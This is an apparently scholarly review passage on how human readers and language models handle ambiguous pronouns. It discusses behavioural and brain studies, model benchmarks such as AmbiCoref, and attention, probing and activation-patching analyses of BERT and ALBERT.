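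Stewart, Holler and Kidd (2007), in *Shallow processing of ambiguous pronouns*, varied whether readers had to resolve the pronoun. They showed 54 people sentences like the one about Paul and Rick, along with versions in which one character was a woman, so that the pronoun's gender showed who it referred to. One group had to answer a question about the pronoun after every sentence, and took 4.7 seconds to read an ambiguous sentence and about 4.1 seconds to read a clear one. The other group got occasional questions that they could answer without resolving the pronoun, such as whether Paul had lent the CD, and took about 4.2 seconds to read either kind of sentence.

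The second group may have picked someone quickly or picked nobody. To find out, the researchers gave 44 new people a second sentence that identified the traveller, such as "He went to the Bahamas and sent Rick a postcard from the hotel", which rules out Rick. If readers had already chosen Paul, they should have slowed down only at "sent Paul a postcard". Instead, they slowed down at both names, taking 1,062 milliseconds to read the name and the next word, compared with 897 when the pronoun had been clear from the start. Stewart and colleagues concluded that readers did not decide who the pronoun meant until they had the information to do so.

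Readers would also slow down with both names if they had guessed Paul half the time and Rick the other half. Stewart and colleagues rejected this explanation because guessing should make an ambiguous pronoun quicker to read, since either man will do, and they found no such speedup. But with only 44 readers, they could have missed a small effect. Grant, Sloggett and Dillon found the speedup in a 2020 eye-tracking study. People spent less time on "The young prince showed the revered king that he would be a fine leader" than on a version with a queen. Readers who guess like this resolve the pronoun without noticing that it is ambiguous.

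A larger Dutch experiment supports the idea that the task affects how people read ambiguous pronouns. *The processing of ambiguous pronominal reference is sensitive to depth of processing* reports data from 147 people who read 60 sentences one word at a time. When the questions required them to resolve the pronoun, they spent 355 milliseconds on the second word after an ambiguous pronoun, compared with 338 and 345 in the two unambiguous versions. With easier questions, the times were 285, 288 and 285, so ambiguity did not slow readers down, nor did it speed them up as Grant and colleagues had found. Readers who had to resolve the pronoun chose the first person named 71% of the time, compared with 54% in the English study.

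Some of the effort experimenters want to measure seems to come from asking people who "he" is. People who read for another purpose may leave the question open or settle it without noticing.

### A brain response to ambiguity

Electrical recordings from the scalp can detect a reaction to an ambiguous pronoun while people are still reading. Jos van Berkum, Mante Nieuwland and their colleagues found that when two characters are equally likely antecedents, the voltage over the front of the head becomes more negative soon after the pronoun and stays that way for some time. Researchers call this response the Nref. The better-known N400 is shorter, peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, is strongest further back on the head, and grows when the word's meaning fits the context poorly.

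*Who is respectful?* reports a related effect for the pronoun "you" in quoted speech, where readers had to use the characters' social status to work out whom the speaker was addressing. The negativity appeared later than in the earlier studies, possibly because an N400 hid its start. Ambiguity therefore seems to affect readers even when resolving the pronoun would require social knowledge rather than gender.

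The Nref is good evidence that people's brains process ambiguous and clear pronouns differently, but it doesn't show that readers could have said what was wrong. It isn't specific to ambiguity either. *Distinct ERP signatures for singular “they” and gender violations* notes that researchers also link negative voltages in this time window to general difficulty fitting a word into the text.

### Clear and ambiguous sentences

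To test computer systems, Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar (2023) generated the *AmbiCoref* dataset, over 96,000 sentences from templates based on psychological studies. Each template comes in two versions. In "Abby called Jane because she wanted to apologize", "she" is probably Abby, while in "Abby called Jane because she is leaving soon" it could be either woman. Online workers could say that the pronoun "definitely" or "likely" meant one of the two people, or that it was ambiguous. They were clearly less confident about the ambiguous versions.

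Four of the five older coreference systems tested hardly changed their output. The fifth, based on a relative of BERT called SpanBERT, changed more, but moving only about 12% of its answers would make the two sets of results match. The researchers looked only at each system's final decision, which can hide a drop in confidence.

Chat models can at least express uncertainty. In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 1,930 of these sentences, about half of each kind, three times each. With the first set of instructions, which were the ones people had received, GPT-4o labelled the ambiguous sentences as ambiguous slightly more often than the unambiguous ones, and Llama labelled both kinds almost the same way.

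The researchers also counted how often all three answers to a sentence agreed. For people, agreement fell from 21.6% on clear sentences to 9.4% on ambiguous ones. For GPT-4o it fell only from 43.5% to 40.4%, and for Llama from 25.7% to 23.6%. The comparison is uneven because repeated runs of one model don't differ as people do, and because three people may disagree about an ambiguous sentence even if each feels sure.

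Next, the researchers tried simpler prompts. Some contained only the sentence and a question such as "Who was sad?", and others also offered "Ambiguous" as an answer. The table gives some of the results in percent. The last column adds the scores on ambiguous and clear sentences. A system that ignored the sentence and said "ambiguous" 60% of the time would score 60 on the ambiguous sentences and at most 40 on the clear ones, so a sum above 100 shows some ability to tell them apart.

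| | Clear sentences answered correctly | Ambiguity detected in ambiguous sentences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, "probably" counted as correct | 77 | 78 | 155 |
| People, only "definitely" counted as correct | 51 | 78 | 129 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 88 | 23 | 111 |
| GPT-4o, invited to answer "Ambiguous" | 42 | 83 | 125 |
| GPT-4o, told to stop and consider whether there is enough context | 37 | 90 | 127 |
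| GPT-4o, asked whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Llama 3.1, question only | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1, invited to answer "Ambiguous" | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1, told to reason step by step | 43 | 75 | 118 |
| o3, invited to answer "Ambiguous" | 42 | 73 | 115 |

Shore and colleagues conclude that models can resolve pronouns or detect ambiguity but can't do both at once, whereas people balance the two. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, showed the same trade-off.

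However, the human result in the first row depends heavily on the scoring. "Probably Chloe" counted as a correct answer when the sentence was clear and as noticing the ambiguity when it was ambiguous. Someone who always said "probably" could therefore do very well on both kinds of sentence without seeing any difference between them. In the later prompts, the models couldn't do this because they had to give a name or say "ambiguous". If "probably" counts as doubt in both kinds of sentence, people's sum falls to 129, compared with GPT-4o's best of 127.

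By that measure, GPT-4o separated ambiguous sentences from clear ones about as well as people did, and Llama did worse. The trade-off is also unsurprising, because anyone who can't separate them perfectly will catch more of the ambiguous sentences by being more cautious, but will also doubt more of the clear ones. The prompts mostly changed how cautious the models were, and the one that mentioned "the ambiguity here" practically gave GPT-4o the answer.

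Many of the clear sentences aren't completely clear either. In "William told Joshua that the saleswoman visited him", "him" could be Joshua, and Shore and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences only favour one reading. A model that calls this sentence ambiguous loses a point even though its answer is defensible. The effect of gender is harder to defend. With the original instructions, GPT-4o gave the expected answer for 52% of the clear sentences about men and 35% of those about women, while people's scores on the two groups differed by less than four points.

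### Four questions about the same pronoun

The wording of the question can matter more than the sentence containing the pronoun. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) uses sentences like "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it". Here "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. If the engineer detached the engine instead, there is no train to send. People are more likely to use "it" after "attached" than after "detached", and they often mean the whole train.

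The researchers asked two small models, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, four questions. When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both models answered yes every time. When asked to pick a referent from a list that included "any of the above objects", they almost never chose that option and usually picked the first object. When an open question asked them to list every possible referent, Aya named one part each time, and Qwen named both parts in half of its answers. They seldom mentioned the train, but when asked whether "it" could be the train, both answered yes about 60% of the time.

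The models could have earned their perfect score on the direct question with a simple rule that calls a pronoun ambiguous whenever the sentence mentions two objects. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of the control sentences, but the same rule would do as well there, because the controls were sentences like "The chef prepared the dish and served it", which mention only one thing that anyone could serve. The question about the train is a better test of whether the models represented the scene, and Aya did badly on it, accepting the train about as often after "detached" as after "attached". The researchers didn't ask people the four questions, and people might have been inconsistent too.

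### Asking for more information

Newer models are very good at working out what pronouns mean in real text. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked models and people whether each of 174 uses of "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, people in general or one particular person. The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, got 94.5% right. The majority vote of 48 people with some language training got 86.2%, although the best individual got 95.7%. These scores are weak evidence of whether models or people notice ambiguity, because Hartmann left out cases that remained ambiguous in context.

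Some comments made sense only with the rest of the conversation, and GPT-5 had to judge when to open it. In one example, the writer complains that "them" posts on social media but doesn't answer an email, and an earlier message shows that "them" refers to one artist. When told to be cautious about looking things up, GPT-5 opened the conversation for only 14 of the 34 comments that Hartmann considered unclear on their own. Without that instruction, it opened the conversation for 28 of the 34, but also for 78 comments that didn't need it. Hartmann's labels may be part of the problem, since GPT-5 got 80% of the unclear comments right when it chose not to look.

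In conversation, a model can ask what the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on general questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has several answers because there are several films. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most models said yes 60 to 80% of the time. When given only the question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. The title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, however, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous.

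An assistant that notices an ambiguity may still have good reason not to ask about it. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) sets up a game in which a shop assistant has to work out which item a customer means. A correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, answering immediately scores 2*p* − 1 on average, while asking one question that resolves the ambiguity and then answering correctly scores 0.9. Asking therefore gives a higher average score only if *p* is below 0.95. If each question lost 0.5 points, the threshold would be 0.75.

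Khebour and Krishnaswamy left a small language model unchanged and trained only an added component that decided whether to ask a question or give an answer. The resulting system asked the right number of questions more consistently than models trained with two standard methods. The original model could already write suitable questions but needed to improve at choosing when to ask them.

People often don't ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another what to build. It found only one builder's question that seemed to be about an ambiguous reference. In the other ambiguous cases, the builders assumed a meaning and went ahead. Khebour and Krishnaswamy cite several studies in which models asked less often than people, so the two may differ only in how often they ask, and the size of that difference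 probably depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Ambiguity that a model doesn't report

A model may represent both readings of an ambiguous pronoun but report only one because of how it was trained. Shore and colleagues suspect that training rewards guessing confidently over admitting doubt, and Su and Cardie make a similar argument about the people who rate models' answers. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation because it seldom mentioned ambiguity when asked a plain question but distinguished the two kinds of sentence fairly well when asked to.

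In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for information about ambiguity that was missing from their answers. They used sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope, and variants such as "with the book", which have only one sensible reading. When asked whether such sentences were ambiguous, four small models were right between 36 and 53% of the time. But a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors of two of the models identified the ambiguous sentences with about 90% accuracy, using the vector at the last noun.

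That doesn't show that the models represented two readings. The sentences were all variations on one original, and many differed only in the last noun. A classifier could do well by separating things people look through, such as telescopes and binoculars, from things they don't. The models clearly encode what a telescope is, but may not use this to work out that the sentence has two meanings.

The second experiment by Stewart and colleagues suggests a test that doesn't depend on what a model says about ambiguity. After "Paul lent Rick the CD before he left for the holidays", a researcher could compare the model's surprisal at the name in "He went to the Bahamas and sent Rick a postcard" and "sent Paul a postcard". If the model had taken "he" to be Paul, surprisal should be much higher at "Paul" than at "Rick". If it still treated both men as possible, surprisal should be about equal, once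 the researcher had swapped the names to cancel out any general preference for one of them. To rule out opposing shortcuts, the researcher would also need unambiguous versions of the sentence, in which the model's expectations should shift sharply towards the right man.

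## Observing attention and internal representations

Researchers can record the attention weights and vectors that a transformer computes while it processes a pronoun. These recordings can show that information about the antecedent is available at some point in the network, but they don't by themselves show whether the model uses it to interpret the pronoun.

### A BERT head that links pronouns to antecedents

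Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 attention heads of a standard BERT model. They treated each head as a small coreference system, taking the word it gave the most weight as its answer. They counted an answer as correct if the word belonged to any earlier expression for the same person or thing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best head, in the fifth layer, and for three simple methods.

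| Method | All expressions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest other expression | 27 | 29 |
| Choose the nearest expression with the same main word | 52 | 47 |
| Apply hand-written rules on wording, gender and number | 69 | 70 |
| Follow BERT's best head | 65 | 64 |

Nobody had trained BERT on coreference, so this was an impressive result in 2019. But the head did slightly worse than the hand-written rules, and the second row shows how easy many of the pronouns were. For a pronoun, the nearest expression with the same main word is usually an earlier use of the same pronoun. Linking each "he" to the previous "he" therefore gets nearly half of the pronouns right without choosing between two names.

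A high attention weight also doesn't mean that a word matters. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to a marker that separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing the weight on this marker would hardly affect BERT's predictions. They suspect that heads with nothing to contribute attend to the marker.

### Layers in which coreference can be read out

Another method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal vectors. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave a probe BERT's vectors for two expressions and trained it to say whether they referred to the same thing. BERT itself stayed unchanged. They repeated this with the first layer only, then the first two, and so on up to all 24, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. They summarised the results as an average:

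expected layer = the sum of (layer number × gain at that layer) ÷ the sum of the gains

If the score rose by 10 points at layer 1, 4 at layer 2 and 6 at layer 10, the expected layer would be (10 + 8 + 60) ÷ 20, or 3.9. This average would not show that half of the improvement came from the first layer.

Across BERT's layers, parts of speech could be read out first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, the roles people play in an event, and finally coreference. This order makes sense if BERT processes who did what before it links expressions. For many of the tasks, though, most examples could be solved within the first seven layers. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that handle the easy cases, while later layers resolve harder ones.

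Probes have two well-known weaknesses. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that a powerful probe may itself learn the task instead of revealing what the model has learned. Tenney and colleagues point out that finding information in a model doesn't show how the model uses it.

*Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) avoids the first problem by comparing vectors without training a classifier. It found that the similarities among BERT's pronoun vectors in different sentences followed the similarities among the antecedents more closely than those among the other nouns. A pronoun's vector therefore seems to contain some information about its antecedent, but the second problem remains.

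### English and French pronouns, layer by layer

*(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?* (Schulz, 2026) applied a similar method to sentences like "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home", where English readers tend to choose the subject as the referent of "he" and French readers the object. Schulz used 16 such constructions, each in English and French. The sentences and people's choices came from *Corpus, experimental and modeling investigations of cross-linguistic differences in pronoun resolution preferences* (Schulz, Burnett and Hemforth, 2021).

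Schulz ran the English sentences through BERT and the French ones through CamemBERT, a French model of the same type. At each of the models' 12 layers, Schulz measured the cosine similarity between the pronoun's vector and each noun's vector, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The model's object bias was the object's similarity minus the subject's. For example, if "he" had a similarity of 0.60 to the object "engineer" and 0.52 to the subject "pilot", the bias would be 0.08. Schulz then correlated this bias with the share of people who chose the object.

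The correlation was 0.50 at layer 1, fell to −0.43 at layer 7, and rose above 0.7 at layers 9 to 11, with a peak of 0.75 at layer 10. At layer 12 it was −0.05, and both models favoured the object. Schulz concludes that the models are sensitive to the difference between English and French preferences, most of all in the upper-middle layers.

That conclusion depends on pooling sentences from two languages and two models. Suppose people choose the object in 20, 20, 40 and 40% of cases for four English sentences, and the English model's biases are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. For four French sentences, people choose it in 60, 60, 80 and 80% of cases, and the French model's biases are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Within each language the correlation is zero, so neither model's biases predict which sentences lead people to choose the object more often. Across all eight sentences, however, the correlation is 0.8.

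The real data may contain more than this, but Schulz doesn't report a correlation for each language separately. BERT and CamemBERT were trained separately on different text, so their vectors could differ for many reasons unrelated to pronouns. The correlation of 0.50 at layer 1 makes this a serious worry, because vectors there still encode little more than the words and their positions. The reversal at layer 7 is also a serious worry, because an arbitrary difference between two models could easily change direction between layers. The agreement between layers 9, 10 and 11 adds less support than it seems, because each layer mostly passes on the vectors it receives.

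The result at layer 12 is easier to explain because the last layer prepares vectors for predicting words. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which probed Dutch and multilingual models on coreference and other tasks, also found that improvement generally stopped in the last layers. But if the preference is missing from the vectors that produce the model's predictions, it is unclear whether it affects those predictions. Better tests would measure correlations within each language or give both sets of sentences to a single multilingual model. Schulz also recommends testing multilingual models.

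### Heads that attend to the antecedent without affecting the pronoun

Translation can test whether attention to an antecedent matters. German has three words for "it" (*er*, *sie* and *es*), and the right one depends on the grammatical gender of the German noun it stands for. If the possible antecedents differ in gender, a model's choice of pronoun indicates which antecedent the model has linked to "it".

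In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) recorded which heads attended from the pronoun to the antecedent. They then forced each head to give the antecedent either 1% or 99% of its attention and measured how often the model preferred the correct translation.

When NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, translated from English into German, only one encoder head attended strongly from "it" to its antecedent. Changing that head's attention had no effect on accuracy. When the model translated into French, several encoder heads attended to the antecedent, but changing any of them had no effect either. Someone looking only at the attention patterns would probably have concluded that these heads resolve the pronoun.

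Other heads did affect accuracy. In a smaller English–German model with an accuracy of 78 to 79%, one head attended to the antecedent in the German text written so far. Reducing that attention to 1% lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it to 99% increased accuracy by more than 5. Attending to the German noun makes sense because it has a grammatical gender and the English one doesn't. Another head gave the antecedent little attention, but forcing it to attend there improved accuracy by up to 2 points, so the model could have used information from that head that it normally didn't receive.

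If changing one attention head makes no difference, it may still be useful, since another head may supply the same information. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes studies in which researchers could remove most of a model's heads without a severe loss in performance. It also describes a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention weights led to the same predictions. Attention patterns help researchers decide which heads to test, but they are weak evidence of how a model interprets a pronoun.

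### Attention and human memory

Attention closely resembles cue-based retrieval, a theory of how people retrieve words from memory as they read. In this theory, a word such as "he" supplies cues, such as a male, singular antecedent. The reader compares these cues with everything in memory at once and retrieves the best match. Timkey and Linzen (2023) explain in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* that the query corresponds to the cues, the keys to the features of the items in memory, and the attention score to the strength of the match. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) adds that the values correspond to the content retrieved.

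The theory predicts that similar items interfere with one another. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an experiment by Julie Van Dyke. People read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". The verb needs a subject, and in the slower version both "resident" and "warehouse" are subjects.

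Attention can produce the same kind of competition. If a query at "he" matched keys only on gender and number, Paul and George would get equal weights. Replacing George with Anna would shift most of the weight to Paul.

Most tests of this parallel have used verbs. People read "are" faster in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than in "The key to the cabinet are on the table", although both are ungrammatical. The usual explanation is that readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" as the subject and miss the error. In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021), Ryu and Lewis found a matching drop in GPT-2's surprisal at the verb. Attention in heads that normally link verbs to subjects also spread more widely when a similar noun was present. But with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", surprisal showed interference while attention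 showed little or none. The surprisal result may not hold for transformers in general, since *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that several models disagreed with one another on such sentences and failed to reproduce the human pattern.

Timkey and Linzen objected that the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which would mean 144 retrievals per word, while the theory allows people only one or two. They built a language model with a single head and tested it on fragments like "The drawer with the handle really cut". Replacing "handle" with "knife" drew attention away from "drawer", since knives cut things. Making the second noun plural, to match "cut", also drew attention away, and the two effects added up. People's judgments of whether the verb was a plausible continuation showed the same pattern. But in GPT-2, one head showed only the effect of number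 and another only the effect of meaning, so the conclusion would have depended on which head was studied.

The single head matched people only loosely in the size of these effects. Without a competing noun, people correctly rejected the verb 75 to 90% of the time, while the head gave the subject only 53 to 56% of the attention going to the two nouns. Meaning also affected the head less than number did, whereas people showed no difference between the two.

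Yoshida and colleagues compared transformers' attention with the reading times of 180 people who read ordinary stories. They measured how widely attention spreads over the earlier words, from 0 if one word gets all of it to 1 if every word gets the same amount. With four earlier words, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68. People read more slowly where attention was more widely spread, even after the researchers accounted for surprisal, word length and word frequency. The effect was small. For a plain transformer, a typical increase in spread (one standard deviation) went with an extra 1.8 milliseconds of reading time, compared with an average of 335.

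A second model, which stores each completed phrase as a single vector, predicted reading times better, with an effect of 2.9 milliseconds. The plain transformer did better only for possessive pronouns such as "his". Yoshida and colleagues suggest that people may use a memory of individual words to find a pronoun's antecedent and a memory of phrases to find a verb's subject. This is the most direct link between attention and human pronoun processing in these studies, but the spread of attention relates to how hard a pronoun is to read and doesn't show which antecedent the model or the reader chose.

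Cue-based retrieval may not fully explain how people resolve pronouns. Schmitz, Winkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic accessibility and interference in pronoun resolution*, tracked people's eyes as they read Dutch texts like "The professor has no son. The last few years he worked". The son matches "he" in gender and number, so the theory predicts interference, but he can't be the antecedent because he doesn't exist. They found almost no sign that such nouns affected reading. People may exclude these nouns before comparing cues, or give this restriction far more weight than gender. A similar test on a transformer could check whether attention from "he" to "son" falls when "a son" becomes "no son".

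### Where the comparison breaks down

A transformer has exact access to every earlier word in its input. Some versions of the theory assume that human memories fade, and people can keep only about one to three items in focus at a time. Interference in a transformer therefore comes from similar attention scores rather than from forgetting, and training can make it very small. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but if the model learns to quadruple all its scores, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02.

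Attention also returns a mixture of the values at several words, whereas in the theory the reader retrieves a single item. Most versions of the theory assume that these items are phrases rather than tokens. In a left-to-right model, the vectors at "Paul" and "George" can't change as later words are processed, so any later information about either man has to be stored in the vectors of later words.

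Even a perfect match between attention and human retrieval wouldn't show whether a model understands the sentence about the phone call. Paul and George match in gender and number, so the query at "available" would have to match some other feature of George's key. That feature might encode that George is the person being called, which would be part of a situation model, or only that his name came second. The attention weight on "George" could be the same in both cases.

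## Intervention experiments on how a model selects an antecedent

To test whether a model uses the information it holds about an antecedent, researchers change a value inside the network and check whether the answer changes. Yamakoshi and colleagues did this with 200 pairs of sentences like the one about Paul and George, in what is still the closest study of how a transformer resolves an ambiguous pronoun. Other researchers have applied similar techniques to simpler choices, such as between "her" and "them" or between two names.

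### Activation patching on the Paul and George pair

The main technique is activation patching, also called interchange intervention. The researcher runs a model on two sentences that differ in one word and saves the vectors from both runs. The researcher then reruns the model on one sentence, replacing a single vector with the one from the same position and layer in the other run, and the model computes its remaining layers from there. If its answer moves towards the answer for the other sentence, the swapped vector carried information that the model uses to choose between the two possible antecedents.

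Yamakoshi and colleagues measured the effect of a swap on the model's choice between the two names as

effect = log(odds before the swap) − log(odds after the swap)

where the odds are the probability of the right name divided by the probability of the wrong one. Suppose a model gives Paul 0.40 and George 0.10 in "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful". The odds are 4. The researcher swaps in one vector from the "available" sentence, and the probabilities become 0.15 for Paul and 0.30 for George, so the odds fall to 0.5. In base-2 logarithms, the effect is 2 − (−1) = 3.

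An effect of 0 means the swap made no difference, and a negative effect means the original vector was pulling the model towards the wrong name. If the odds for Paul in the unaltered "available" sentence are 0.25, swapping every vector would give an effect of 2 − (−2) = 4. The single swap therefore moved the model three quarters of the way from one sentence's preference to the other's. Because the measure uses only the ratio of the two names' probabilities, 0.0004 and 0.0001 count the same as 0.40 and 0.10. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this could add noise when the model gives both names very low probabilities.

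Patching can also trace where information goes. Before the first layer, the two sentences differ only at the context word, "successful" or "available". Swapping the vector there has the full effect because it amounts to changing the word, but the vector at "Paul" is the same in both sentences, so swapping it has no effect. If swapping the vector at "Paul" in a later layer has an effect, information from the context word must have reached that position, and the model must be using it.

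### The four versions of each pair

Yamakoshi and colleagues took 38 of their pairs from a set of Winograd schemas and 162 from the filtered part of WinoGrande. In each pair, the two candidates come first, then the gap, then the context word. The team edited the sentences into the four versions in the table, which also gives the largest ALBERT model's strict and weak scores in percent.

| Version | Example | Strict | Weak |
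|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't [successful / available] | 31.5 | 81.5 |
| Context and grammar | They tried to call George but ___ [weren't successful / wasn't available] | 88.5 | 100 |
| Grammar | They tried to call George but ___ [weren't / wasn't] ___ | 88.5 | 100 |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't [accessible / available] | – | – |

ALBERT was much better at using the verb's number than at using the meaning of the context word. When it had both cues, it did no better than with number alone.

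The researchers also tested GPT-4 and 199 people on the context version. GPT-4 got 51.0% on the strict score, and 67.3% when it reasoned step by step. People got 94.1%. The gap was much smaller on single sentences, where GPT-4 got 82% and people got 87%.

The two human figures must have been calculated differently, because accuracy on pairs can't be higher than accuracy on single sentences. Each sentence received about 20 answers, and no participant saw both sentences of a pair. The 87% looks like the share of individual answers that were right. The 94.1% must come from pooling the answers to each sentence, perhaps by taking the majority, though Yamakoshi and colleagues don't state the rule. Neither 94.1% nor 67.3% corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 200, so the researchers may have dropped ties or averaged over something.

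A person who was right 87% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get about 76% of pairs right (0.87 × 0.87), so the 94.1% is better read as a score for the group. Pooling answers probably helps people more than it helps GPT-4, because GPT-4's 50 runs on each question are likely to differ less than people's answers do. Comparing scores on single sentences is fairer, and there GPT-4 scores five points lower than people.

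### The route from the context word to the pronoun

The intervention experiments focused on the largest ALBERT, which scored highest among the open models. It has 64 attention heads and 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Every layer uses the same weights, so head 8 in layer 3 is the same head as head 8 in layer 10, which makes it easier to work out what each head does.

Swapping the vector at the context word had a large effect in the early layers, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. By then the information had spread to other positions. Swaps had an effect at the gap from layer 6, at the neutral words in the rest of the sentence from layer 7, and at the two candidates from layer 9. In the Paul and George sentence, the neutral positions that mattered early on were "tried to call" and the comma. Commas may be a convenient place for a model to collect information about a phrase, since they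 have little meaning of their own.

The researchers then tested each head separately. After correction for the number of tests, 23 of the 64 heads had a significant effect in at least one layer and position, and 11 passed a much stricter threshold. To find out what these heads were doing, the researchers also swapped their queries, keys and values one at a time. They describe the following route:

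1. Heads 8 and 11 carry information from the context word to neutral positions.
2. Heads 45 and 53 carry it to the two candidates.
3. In the last layer, head 60 attends from the gap to one of the candidates and so determines the answer.

Swapping the candidates' keys strongly affected that last step, so the context word has already changed their keys by the time head 60 compares Paul with George. When the context word is "available", George's key becomes the better match.

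When the verb's number was enough, information took a much shorter route, straight from "weren't" or "wasn't" to the gap. From layer 7 onwards, swaps at the gap had by far the largest effect. Head 8 also took part, mainly by moving information from the verb to the gap. The largest RoBERTa model showed a similar contrast between the two versions, but the smaller models did not.

The three steps describe a general direction of flow, not a strict sequence, because a head that works in every layer can contribute to several steps. Judging by the layers in which effects began, information reached the gap slightly before it reached the neutral words, and well before it reached the candidates. Some of it probably also took a direct path. The clearest result for head 8 at the context word comes from layer 10, but head 45 was already affecting the candidates in layer 8.

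The route also depends on ALBERT using the words on both sides of a position. Left-to-right models, including most chat systems, can't add information from "available" to the earlier vectors at "Paul" and "George", so they can't select the antecedent in exactly this way. They may select it when the names appear again later, as in the question "Who wasn't available, Paul or George?"

### Whether the route involves a situation model

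Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the longer route may involve building and using a rudimentary situation model. To use the word "successful", the model has to relate it to the attempt to call, and the effects at "tried to call" are consistent with its doing so. Number agreement does not require this, and in that case the information bypassed the rest of the sentence. When both cues were available, swaps at the gap again had the largest effect, so the model seems to use the short route whenever it can.

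But the two versions differ in other ways. The verb is right next to the gap and only has to match the missing word in number. The context word is usually further away, and its meaning is the cue. Any cue based on meaning, even a crude association between two words, might take a longer route through the model.

The researchers raise this worry themselves. Given only "___ was tasty", a reader would prefer "pie" to "boat". If ALBERT solved the pairs this way, the 23 heads would be a circuit for word preferences. The researchers respond with the check described earlier, based on the context word's initial vector. It worked for 14% of the pairs that ALBERT solved, about the same share as for all 200 pairs, so ALBERT's successes weren't concentrated in the pairs that this method could solve.

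That counts against the simplest kind of association, but the check is weak. Words that often go together, such as an adjective and a noun, can have dissimilar vectors. ALBERT could also form the association between "tasty" and "pie" over several layers, which a test of the initial vectors would miss. A more direct test would give ALBERT only the end of the sentence and see which candidate it prefers, much as Elazar and colleagues did with RoBERTa. Another option is to repeat the analysis using only pairs with two people's names.

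The synonym version doesn't answer the objection either. Swapping vectors between "accessible" and "available" had no significant effect on average, which shows that the results don't come merely from replacing one word with another. But the two words suit the same candidates, so a system that relied on word preferences would pass this control too. The average could also hide effects in individual sentences if some swaps favoured one candidate and some the other.

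The main results come from only 58 of the 200 pairs, those in which ALBERT met the strict standard in both the context version and the grammar version. Looking at successes is a reasonable way to study how a model succeeds, but a model that is only slightly sensitive to context will also meet the strict standard in some pairs, because it has no strong preference there for either candidate. Effects were similar in pairs that ALBERT passed only on the weak score, so the route is probably not peculiar to those 58. The route describes what the model does when the context word moves it toward the correct candidate, which does not establish reliable understanding.

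Swapping one head at a time misses heads that duplicate each other's information, and it counts the joint effect twice when two heads work only in combination. Yamakoshi and colleagues note both problems, but testing every combination of 64 heads would take far too long.

The experiment gives good evidence that ALBERT combines the context word with other parts of the sentence before choosing an antecedent. A small situation model could explain that, but so could a learned link between "available" and "tried to call". The preprint's abstract describes the pathways through which situation models "are constructed", which the published abstract softens to "may be constructed".

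A stronger test would swap vectors between sentences with different wording. If George's vector encodes that he is the person being called, the same information from Beth's vector in "Anna phoned Beth" should work equally well in its place. The swap would have to replace only the part of the vector that encodes the role, without changing the person's identity, which newer methods attempt.

### Changing the preferred candidate in newer models

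No one seems to have published a repeat of this head-by-head analysis on a current model. In the nearest equivalent, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion) questions such as what "it" refers to in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

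To find out which candidate a vector encoded, the researchers copied it into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the vector for "x" in the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about a flower, they counted the vector as encoding the flower. They did this for many positions and layers and calculated how much more often they could read out the sensible candidate than the other. When they told the models to follow the most sensible reading, the sensible candidate had a small lead of 0.11 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama, on a scale from −1 to 1. The lead disappeared when they told the models to choose the reading that made no sense, so the measure reflects more than a fixed link between the words of the sentence.

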